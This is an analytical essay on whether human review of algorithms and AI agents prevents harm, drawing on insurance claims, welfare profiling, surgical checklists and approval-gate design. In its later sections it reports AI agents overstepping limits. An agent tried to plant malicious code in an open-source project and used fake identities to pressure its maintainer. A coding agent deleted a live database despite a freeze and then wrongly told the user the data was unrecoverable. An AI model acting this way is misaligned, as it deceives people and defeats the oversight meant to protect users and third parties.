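Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor apparently had the records too, so in this case access to information was not enough to get the refusal overturned.

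The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a controlled experiment in which reviewers had no more information than the software. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe the design:

1. In Italy and Germany, 528 people spent five minutes adding numbers and then played a trust game, in which they received money and chose how much to return.
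2. The researchers trained software to predict who would add well, as a stand-in for hiring, and who would return the most money, as a stand-in for lending. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. A "fair" version left both out.
3. The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between two of these people, 12 times over. Roughly a third had no advice, a third had the fair system and a third had the generic one. The researchers told them which kind they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

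The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, which was discriminatory. They followed neither very closely. Even when a system rated one candidate two grades higher, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. But the advice still affected their choices. They favoured women without advice, neither sex with the fair system, and men with the generic system. The fair system did not reduce bias over nationality.

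Gaudeul and colleagues use the term algorithm aversion for the opposite of automation bias, in which a reviewer often rejects advice whether it is good or bad. Such a reviewer will produce a log full of decisions that look independent, so frequent disagreement is poor evidence of good oversight.

The experiment gave participants a reason to accept discriminatory advice. Their pay depended on how well a chosen candidate had performed, and most would have earned more by always following either system. The generic system was also somewhat more accurate, and nobody faced a complaint or a lawsuit for discriminating. A real recruiter might be more cautious, and could also read a CV or meet the candidate. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is a fair reading of the result for reviewers who have only the same information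 as the software.

People can also follow advice much more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and participants' choices tended to match the biased suggestions they saw. Participants may have used the suggestions to break the tie.

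### Seconds per decision

ProPublica's documents show that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for roughly 75 doctors over those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said manual review would mean hiring many more doctors.

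More time alone would not have helped much, because a doctor who never opens the file learns little more in five minutes than in one second. But requiring doctors to open the file could have protected patients, even if the doctors had never disagreed with the software, by making small claims more expensive to refuse than to pay. Former executives said an ordinary refusal can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would stop 17,800 payments a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A full review would have cost more than that, so these refusals were profitable only because doctors could sign them quickly.

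Cigna disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. In a longer reply, Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it reviews are paid automatically, and that its refusals make up less than 1% of all claims. Cigna says nobody goes without care because of the review, since it happens after treatment. It adds that doctors in its network should not bill the patient for a refused claim and can resubmit it with a corrected code. It also says that savings go to its clients and that its doctors have no incentive to refuse claims.

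These points limit the likely harm, since the bills are small and many never reach the patient. They don't address the complaint about the doctors, because the 94% figure describes claims that no doctor needed to see. Cigna (2023) said the software is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm, and Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" in its answer to a lawsuit, but the label doesn't affect how long a doctor looks at a claim.

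In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of that lawsuit to proceed. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the patients' health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the software. The judge rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was deciding only whether the patients' claim was plausible. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, with trial set for 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

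### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

*How context matters* (2025), a study of frontline welfare staff, notes that research on human oversight had focused on people's cognitive limitations. Employers also affect how often reviewers disagree with the system, and Polish job centres are the clearest example.

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. It used 24 questions and filled in eight of the answers from existing records. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and chose the closest answers from a fixed list. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About a third of people were put in the third profile, and most of them could get almost no help.

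Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Counsellors were expected to type a justification for any change, but they did not have to explain accepting the profile. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect the changes.

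AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

A counsellor who wrongly accepted a profile could blame the software, but one who wrongly changed it had recorded their name and a reason, which made the mistake easy to attribute to them. A log meant to make human decisions visible can therefore discourage people from overriding the system. Job centres could have reduced this pressure by also asking counsellors to justify a random sample of acceptances, though that would have taken time they didn't have.

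The 0.58% figure also understates the counsellors' influence, because they affected the score through the answers they entered. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, for example, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the person only lacked an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if the problem was hygiene. Some counsellors made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Jobseekers could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and could not appeal.

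A counsellor who has already chosen the answers has less reason to change the result. An auditor who looked only at the log would wrongly conclude that the software made nearly every decision. Human judgment still affected who received help, but at a point where nobody recorded it and the jobseeker could not challenge it.

Reviewers can also defer to a system because of how they see their job. After the Joint Research Centre experiment, the researchers held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals. These participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. We can't tell from 13 volunteers how common this attitude is, but their responses suggest that an employer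 that wants reviewers to object has to tell them so.

Cigna doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A count of cases can encourage speed even without a bonus, but nobody has measured whether this one did.

### Losing the skill to judge

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described another problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better, then rely on a person to take over when the machine fails. That person has less practice than before and has to handle the cases the machine could not. Operators may be least prepared when failures are rare, because they seldom get to practice.

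Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" over a much longer period than the approval fatigue they describe in tired users. As an agent takes over more of the work, its user spends less time looking for evidence and comparing explanations, so the user becomes worse at noticing mistakes and relies on the agent more. People who learn a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skill.

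The best measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

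The rest of the argument has weaker support:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who write essays with a language model show weaker brain connectivity | Measured in early work, which did not test whether they could catch errors |
| Developers find it dull to supervise coding agents and lose touch with the code | Developers' own accounts |
| Long use of agents makes people worse at overseeing them | Argued from studies of other automation and early studies of AI |
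| Poor oversight then affects the feedback used to train later systems | Argued as a possible feedback loop |

Skill loss probably explains little of what happened at Cigna. One of the doctors who refused tens of thousands of claims had been a medical director there for over 30 years, and experience doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't open the file. Skill loss could matter more among new loan officers or caseworkers who have only ever reviewed scores. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers, rotating them and finding ways to preserve their expertise. An employer could, for example, have reviewers decide some cases before they see the system's answer.

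### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. They include laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on two kinds of American risk score. He found three approaches:

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Green's objection |
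|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A nominal reviewer can take a decision outside the rule |
| Human discretion over the result | 14 | People often reject good advice and accept bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Nobody defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

Human input usually counts as "meaningful" if the person has the authority to overrule the system, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information. Green cites evidence against relying on any of these conditions. American judges can overrule risk scores, and often do so to detain people whose scores supported release. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

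Green's first conclusion is that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. The Joint Research Centre's later experiment supports this. The professionals in it had full authority and saw how each characteristic affected the grade, but they still gave fair and discriminatory advice the same weight.

Green also cites an exception from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors. A technical fault had made the tool display some wrong scores, so the researchers could compare the staff's decisions with the scores it should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides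 needed a supervisor's approval.

These staff had information that did not depend on the score. They knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history in the county's records. Polish counsellors met the people they were assessing, but they had about five minutes, which they spent filling in the score's questionnaire. In both systems, overriding the score was more trouble than accepting it, so paperwork alone does not explain why the Polish counsellors changed so few profiles. The Allegheny study measured screening decisions, not what later happened to the children, but it is good evidence that reviewers can notice a faulty score when they have other facts to compare it with.

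Green also concludes that oversight policies lend legitimacy to poor systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in risk scores, but it allowed judges to consider them in sentencing as long as the judges kept their discretion. Green replies that a judge's discretion does not make a score more accurate, and that a court that distrusts a score on its own has little reason to trust it when a judge is involved. He adds that agencies can praise an algorithm's precision when they adopt it and then call it merely advisory when people object, as the Austrian employment service did with software that assessed jobseekers.

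This conclusion rests on less evidence than the first. Green's examples show officials using human oversight to defend systems they wanted, but he does not measure how many of those systems they would otherwise have dropped or improved.

### Testing reviewers before adopting the system

Green wants agencies to get approval before they use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. An agency would first have to publish a written case that the algorithm suits the decision. He would prohibit some uses, such as police facial recognition, but he does not propose banning all algorithms or removing human reviewers. An algorithm would have a larger role where it had passed rigorous tests and the decision needed little individual discretion. People would decide alone where the decision needed a lot of discretion and the algorithm was untrustworthy.

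If the agency planned to have people review the results, it would also need evidence that they could do so. Researchers would test the review process first on members of the public, since those experiments are quick and cheap, and then on the officials who would use it. The agency would keep monitoring overrides after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before it took effect, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology.

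Under this scheme, the agency would have to show that the reviewer improved decisions, rather than just name one. The tests could still mislead, because officials who know that researchers are watching may take more care than they would with a caseload of 234 people. A realistic test would have to reproduce the caseload and paperwork as well as the software. The scheme could also leave people with worse human decisions until an accurate algorithm was approved. It covers only government, so a regulator would have to impose a similar rule on private insurers like Cigna.

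Poland adopted its profiling software without public scrutiny of how it worked. The ministry refused to disclose the scoring rules until a court ordered it to in 2016. The state audit office later found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, partly because it was more likely to assign single mothers, disabled people and rural residents to the third profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have decided what data the tool could use, and the government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

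## When a required checkpoint prevents harm

A required human check can prevent harm even if the person rarely refuses anything. Such a check looked close to useless at Cigna, where doctors signed refusals in seconds, and in Poland, where job counsellors almost never changed a profile. But a check can slow a failure down, make people prepare, bring in facts that the system lacks, and stop a dishonest employee from acting alone. The best measurements come from surgery, where a safety checklist seemed to save many lives in one study but had little visible effect after the government of Ontario pressed every hospital to use it.

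### What a checkpoint can do besides catch errors

Suppose a fault makes an agent close customer accounts that it should leave open. Without a checkpoint, it closes 20 a second, or 12,000 in ten minutes. If a clerk must approve each closure and takes ten seconds to do so, the agent closes only 60 in that time, even if the clerk approves them all. The clerk catches none of the errors, but customers may phone to complain before many more accounts are closed. An automated limit on closures would work just as well and cost less, so the slower pace is a reason to prefer a checkpoint only if the alternative has no such limit.

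A check can also improve the work that comes before it. An engineer who has to present a database change to a colleague will probably make a backup first and work out how to reverse the change. Even if the colleague approved every request, the requirement would still have prevented harm. Testing whether the colleague catches planted errors would not measure this benefit.

Reviewers sometimes know things that no software could look up. An agent that proposes to cancel a supplier's contract may have no record that the firm's lawyers are settling a dispute with that supplier. A manager who has heard about the talks can stop the cancellation without being any better than the agent at reading contracts.

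Requiring a second person's approval makes fraud harder. Banks commonly have one employee enter a large payment and another release it. At Barings, a British bank, Nick Leeson ran both the trading desk in Singapore and the office that settled its trades, so he could hide his losses, which reached £827 million and bankrupted the bank in 1995.

Even poor reviewers can deter an insider if one refusal leads to an investigation. Suppose they notice 14% of fraudulent requests, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. If each attempt is independent, they have a 78% chance of catching someone who tries ten times. The calculation fails if the same trick works every time, or if the colleague approves everything, which a dishonest employee is well placed to know. (The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches guards more against mistakes than against dishonesty.)

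### The checklist in eight cities

A surgical team using the World Health Organization's checklist stops three times: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. At the second stop, everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, the site and the procedure. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the likely blood loss, and the team confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics they need within the past hour.

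Like an approval gate, the checklist makes people stop before doing something they can't undo, although no machine is involved and the people answering the questions are mostly the ones doing the work.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared surgical patients before and after eight hospitals introduced a safety checklist. The hospitals were in places as different as Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

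Better preparation probably explains part of this, and it can help patients without anyone refusing to operate. The share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%, and three hospitals had to change where they gave the antibiotics. At one of the poorer sites, that share rose from 30% to 96% and the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%.

The results from another hospital are harder to explain. Before the checklist, its staff already carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients, and that figure didn't change. Complications still fell, from 11.6% to 7.0%. The teams may have communicated better, which the researchers did not measure, or something unrelated to the checklist may have changed. The researchers did not randomise the hospitals, and they acknowledge that people may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study.

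### What happened when Ontario required it

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used health records to compare outcomes before and after each hospital adopted a checklist.

| | Eight-city study | Ontario study |
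|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Outpatient surgery | About 10% | About 61% |
| Support for staff | A local leader, feedback on weaknesses, training and a visit from the researchers | Left mostly to each hospital, with no required team training |
| When the "after" period began | The first week of use | Three months after adoption |
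| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant. Unplanned returns to the operating room fell from 1.94% to 1.78%, but two other complications became more common.

Atul Gawande, the surgeon whose team helped develop the checklist, objected that the study had too few deaths to detect a benefit. Urbach and colleagues say that more than 200,000 operations were enough. Their results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they rule out a halving like the one in 2009 but not a smaller benefit. If the checklist caused the whole fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months.

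In *When checklists work and when they don't*, Gawande also argues that the researchers measured too early. This objection is slightly awkward because the eight-city study started counting in the first week. Gawande answers that a few sites with eager leaders can change in weeks, while a large system takes longer. At US veterans' hospitals, deaths began to fall only after three months.

### Real use or ticked boxes

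Gawande's main complaint is that nobody knows whether Ontario's surgical teams used the checklist. The hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% from then on. But these were their own figures, and a nurse often filled in the record.

For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in 2011, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely or inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. One Ontario surgeon said nurses were "biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Only about 6% of those invited took part, so the interviews can't show how common these practices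 were. Urbach was one of the researchers, so this account of poor use doesn't come only from the checklist's supporters.

Observers elsewhere have found the same gap. According to Gawande, almost all UK hospitals reported adopting the checklist, but observers saw teams follow its critical elements in just 9% of cases. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 operations in Copenhagen with the patients' records. The records showed staff completing 89% of the items, but the video showed 47%. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have done some of the rest silently. But the teams knew they were being filmed, which may have made them more thorough than usual.

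Poor use explains the Ontario result only if proper use saves lives, and the evidence for that is weaker than the 2009 figures suggest. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a 2019 debate, Urbach and Justin Dimick point out that the one published randomised trial, at two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. They also argue that the striking results come from hospitals or teams that chose to use the checklist fully. In South Carolina, deaths fell 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary programme, but those hospitals may have been improving anyway, and the programme had no overall effect across the state.

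Alex Haynes and Gawande, by contrast, cite Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell 39% during a national safety programme that included the checklist. Deaths did not fall similarly among patients who had no operation, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. But Haynes and Gawande accept that the checklist's effect may be inseparable from that of the training that comes with it.

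The surgical checklist probably reduces deaths when teams use it properly, though by less than half. The evidence about Ontario's mandate is clearer. The province required hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist, and they reported nearly perfect use without a large fall in deaths. A legal demand for proof can go wrong in this way, although the paperwork doesn't seem to have replaced any better protection.

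Making the pause useful costs much more than making it compulsory. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, said in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that someone running a state's health system should ask for $10 million to introduce this one practice.

### The maintainer who refused

In a 2026 incident, a human check stopped an AI agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a difficult cybersecurity challenge. It gave them access to the open internet and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, so the conditions differed from those of ordinary products.

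AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went outside the test and took 19 actions that targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

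The maintainer had several advantages over a typical reviewer. The agent could not add the code without the maintainer's approval. The maintainer could judge the change against the project's needs instead of relying on the agent's account, and nobody's deadline depended on saying yes. The change was also unsolicited and came from a stranger, which gave the maintainer more reason to examine it than one of many requests from their own assistant would.

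But AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". An agent that can approach many projects needs only one careless maintainer. If each of 50 maintainers had a 95% chance of refusing, and their decisions were independent, the agent would have a 92% chance of getting its code accepted somewhere. A bank employee may go to prison after one refusal, but an agent can keep trying with little risk unless its operator notices and shuts it down.

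The approval requirement also made the maintainer a target. An agent that needs a person's consent to finish its task may try to deceive that person, as this one did without being told to. A stronger agent might write a more persuasive case for its code, and the reviewer would be no better at judging it.

AISI's remedies are mostly technical. It is restricting internet access during these tests and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Its existing security monitoring detected the activity only after it had happened, from unusual data transfers, although staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. The incident supports keeping a human check as a backup to automated ones rather than as the only safeguard.

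AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, but a clear prohibition might not have been enough. In later simulated tests, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attacked software it had been told not to attack, as Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*.

### A code freeze that nothing enforced

The same weakness had already caused a user to lose his data, at least temporarily. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data,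 but he tried anyway and succeeded.

Lemkin had required approval, but only in written instructions that the agent could fail to follow. No software blocked the command until he approved it. A firm could put the same rule in its policy documents and wrongly believe it had an approval gate.

An enforced gate would at least have made the agent wait. Lemkin might still have approved the command, because it was reportedly a routine one for updating a database, and its text would not have shown that it would delete his records. But he had ordered a freeze, so any request should have seemed odd, and a prompt is much more useful when the reviewer doesn't expect one.

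Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. Unlike a gate, which would have depended on Lemkin understanding the command, separate databases would have protected his records whatever he clicked.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

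A checkpoint can also require reviewers to think before they learn what the system recommends. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI system offered suggestions, some of them wrong.

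Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think:

- They chose an answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- They waited before the suggestion appeared.
- They saw the suggestion only if they asked for it.

People using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw an explanation straight away. That result combines all three designs, so it is only indirect evidence for having people decide first. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which is a problem for any firm whose reviewers can choose their own tools. The designs were more beneficial for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

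A later experiment with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so deciding first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

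The method suits decisions that a person could make unaided, such as whether to interview a candidate. It is harder to use when an agent proposes a command, because the reviewer has no question to answer beforehand. A developer could still write down which records a job should affect and then compare that list with the agent's plan. This takes time, so it is realistic only for a few important actions.

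### When a gate is worth its cost

Whether to put a gate in front of a particular kind of action depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *c* the reviewer's added catch rate, *L* the loss that nobody could recover afterwards, and *w* the cost of one review, including the delay and any good actions refused. If the gate's only benefit is catching errors, it is worthwhile when

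*p* × *c* × *L* > *w*.

In this invented example, one action in 1,000 is harmful. A proper review of a database deletion costs $25 of an engineer's time, and a ten-second look at a file edit costs 28 cents.

| Action | Added catch rate | Unrecoverable loss | Expected saving per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete live records, few other prompts | 40% | $100,000 | $40 | $25 |
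| Delete live records, after dozens of prompts | 10% | $100,000 | $10 | $25 |
| Delete live records, with a tested backup | 40% | $1,000 | $0.40 | $25 |
| Edit a project file | 40% | $50 | $0.02 | $0.28 |

The gate is worthwhile only in the first row, where the stakes are high, the deletion is irreversible and the engineer isn't tired of prompts. A backup makes the deletion reversible, which removes most of the reason for a reviewer. A bank transfer or an email to a customer can't be undone this way, so a gate is easier to justify there if enough is at stake.

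The second row shows why firms shouldn't add gates just to be safe. Asking the engineer to approve every file edit costs more than it saves. It can also cause approval fatigue, as seemed to happen among Anthropic's testers, and that can make the database gate worthless. The kind of prompt also matters, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual commands.

How much a reviewer adds to the catch rate also depends on whether they have information that the automated check lacks. A reviewer who can open the customer's file, ring the supplier or compare a change with the needs of the project may notice what the software could not. Looking into these things takes minutes, so a firm that wants the benefit has to accept that each review will cost more.

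A reviewer who notices a problem but doesn't dare refuse provides no protection. Some of the people Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed described nurses who were intimidated by doctors or too shy to speak up. Software can create the same problem by offering a control that nobody has the time or standing to use. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

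Hospitals in Michigan set out to reduce infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. Peter Pronovost, who led the project, had staff use a checklist and stop any doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. According to Leape, each hospital's chief executive had to sign a commitment to the project, and staff prepared for five months before it began. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of use within 18 months, as quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*. The project had no control group and changed several things at once, so the power to stop a doctor may explain only part of the drop.

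## Designs that keep a person answerable without approving every action

A company can make a named person answerable for what an agent does without having anyone approve each action. Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers' invoices. A fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails a new bank account number, followed by an invoice for €4,800. Five designs deal with this fraud differently and leave different records of who decided what. The company could combine them.

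### Limits that someone signs in advance

The finance director lists the suppliers the agent may pay, caps each payment at €5,000 and the monthly total at €200,000, and sets an expiry date. She signs these terms, and software outside the agent refuses any payment that breaks them. Signed payment mandates and automatic trading limits work in a similar way. Even if the agent malfunctions badly, it can't pay out more than €200,000 in a month. An investigator can see who set the limits, when, and which payments the software refused.

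The fraudulent invoice passes the checks because the supplier is on the list and €4,800 is under the cap. The director could have restricted payments to bank accounts already on file, but only if she had anticipated this kind of fraud.

She also needs a way to step in after the agent starts work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a control that applies only before the work starts, such as an initial consent screen, does not let people intervene and interrupt as Article 14 of the AI Act requires. Someone at the company must therefore be able to freeze the agent or withdraw its authority.

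### Approving the plan and then the finished work

An agent proposes to pay 140 invoices on Friday, and a finance manager approves the list. The agent prepares the payments, and the manager checks the finished batch before the bank releases it. The record shows the manager's two decisions, which cover all 140 payments, and any differences between the approved list and the finished batch.

The manager may notice a duplicate or a supplier the company no longer uses, but a plan that lists only names and amounts won't show that an account number has changed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes the general problem that someone who approves a plan can't catch a low-level error, while someone who sees every step may miss the step that matters.

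Checking the finished work doesn't reliably catch problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible failure. People who missed these defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks instead of tests that would have exposed the defects, and some misread the evidence. In the finance manager's case, a generic check would confirm that the batch adds up to the planned total. Comparing each account number with last month's would expose the fraud, and software could highlight the changes.

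Some of the harm an agent causes doesn't show in its finished work. If the agent sent the fraudster a confidential contract while querying the invoice, the payment batch would look the same. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise agents as they work.

### Restricted access and reversible actions

The company lets the agent prepare payments but not change suppliers' bank details, and holds every payment for two days so that staff can cancel it. The fraudster's email can no longer make the agent change the account. But the agent may pass the request to an employee who makes the change without checking, and the hold helps only if somebody notices the fraud in time. The record shows who set the agent's permissions and what the agent tried to do, but it usually contains no human decision about a particular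 payment.

An approval gate blocks a payment unless someone approves it, while a hold releases the payment unless someone vetoes it in time. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind, and classify a limited time to veto as a switch. The release of a held payment therefore doesn't prove that a person decided to pay. A company that needed this proof would have to require a sign-off before release, which would turn the hold into a gate.

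### Referring only unusual cases to a person

An automated check lets routine payments through and refers the rest to an employee. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule: refer an action if the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set limit. Bank transfers are hard to reverse, so applying the rule literally would mean referring every invoice. The company would do better to refer the first payment to any new or changed account. An employee could then ring the supplier on a number the company already had and discover the fraud.

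The record names a person for each referred payment. For the others, it names only whoever wrote the rule.

Referring fewer cases also limits approval fatigue. In an example from *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a dangerous request is more likely to get through when a system refers 500 actions a day than when it refers five.

The number of referrals depends on how well the software identifies its own likely mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. For 10,000 invoices, the first system would require 960 more reviews than the second.

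If the software wrongly classifies a case as routine, no person sees it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible for common cases, but a clean record is weak evidence about rare ones. An agent that has paid 300 invoices without a mistake could plausibly get one in 100 wrong.

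### Auditing a sample afterwards

An auditor picks 5% of last month's payments at random and confirms each one with the supplier. The audit can't stop the €4,800 payment and has a 5% chance of finding it. If the fraudster got 20 such payments through, the chance of finding at least one would be about 64%. The audit also lets the company estimate how many errors got past all its other checks, which it can't do from an approval log.

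US law combines this kind of audit with limits on workload. Federal rules for laboratories that screen cervical smears, reproduced on omb.report, require a supervisor to recheck 10% of the cases that each screener judged negative. The results help determine the screener's slide limit, which the supervisor reassesses at least every six months. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Over an eight-hour day, that allows nearly five minutes per slide, compared with the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on a claim.

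### How three firms divide the work

In August 2026 Anthropic described how three customers use Claude Code's automated check. All three keep human approval for a few kinds of action.

Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, also blocks the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete whole folders. One engineer, Kai Zhou, started an agent at 10 p.m. and in the morning found three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a person can review before adding them to the project. When the agent comments on a colleague's code on his behalf, Zhou approves each comment before it goes out.

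Nuro had considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let engineers skip permission checks altogether. It evidently accepted the automated check, so legal caution did not lead it to require human approval of every command.

At Gusto, a software company serving small businesses, agents connect to other services through a gateway that restricts their permissions. An automated check blocked at least one action in about 10% of one team's sessions since mid-May. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer there, approves each step by hand when working on production infrastructure. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, set the check not to approve messages to other people.

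These are a vendor's accounts of satisfied customers, and none includes a catch rate. They do show that firms can require approval for sensitive actions without requiring it for every action. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, explains that the developers of Cursor, another coding tool, also introduced an automated check partly because of approval fatigue.

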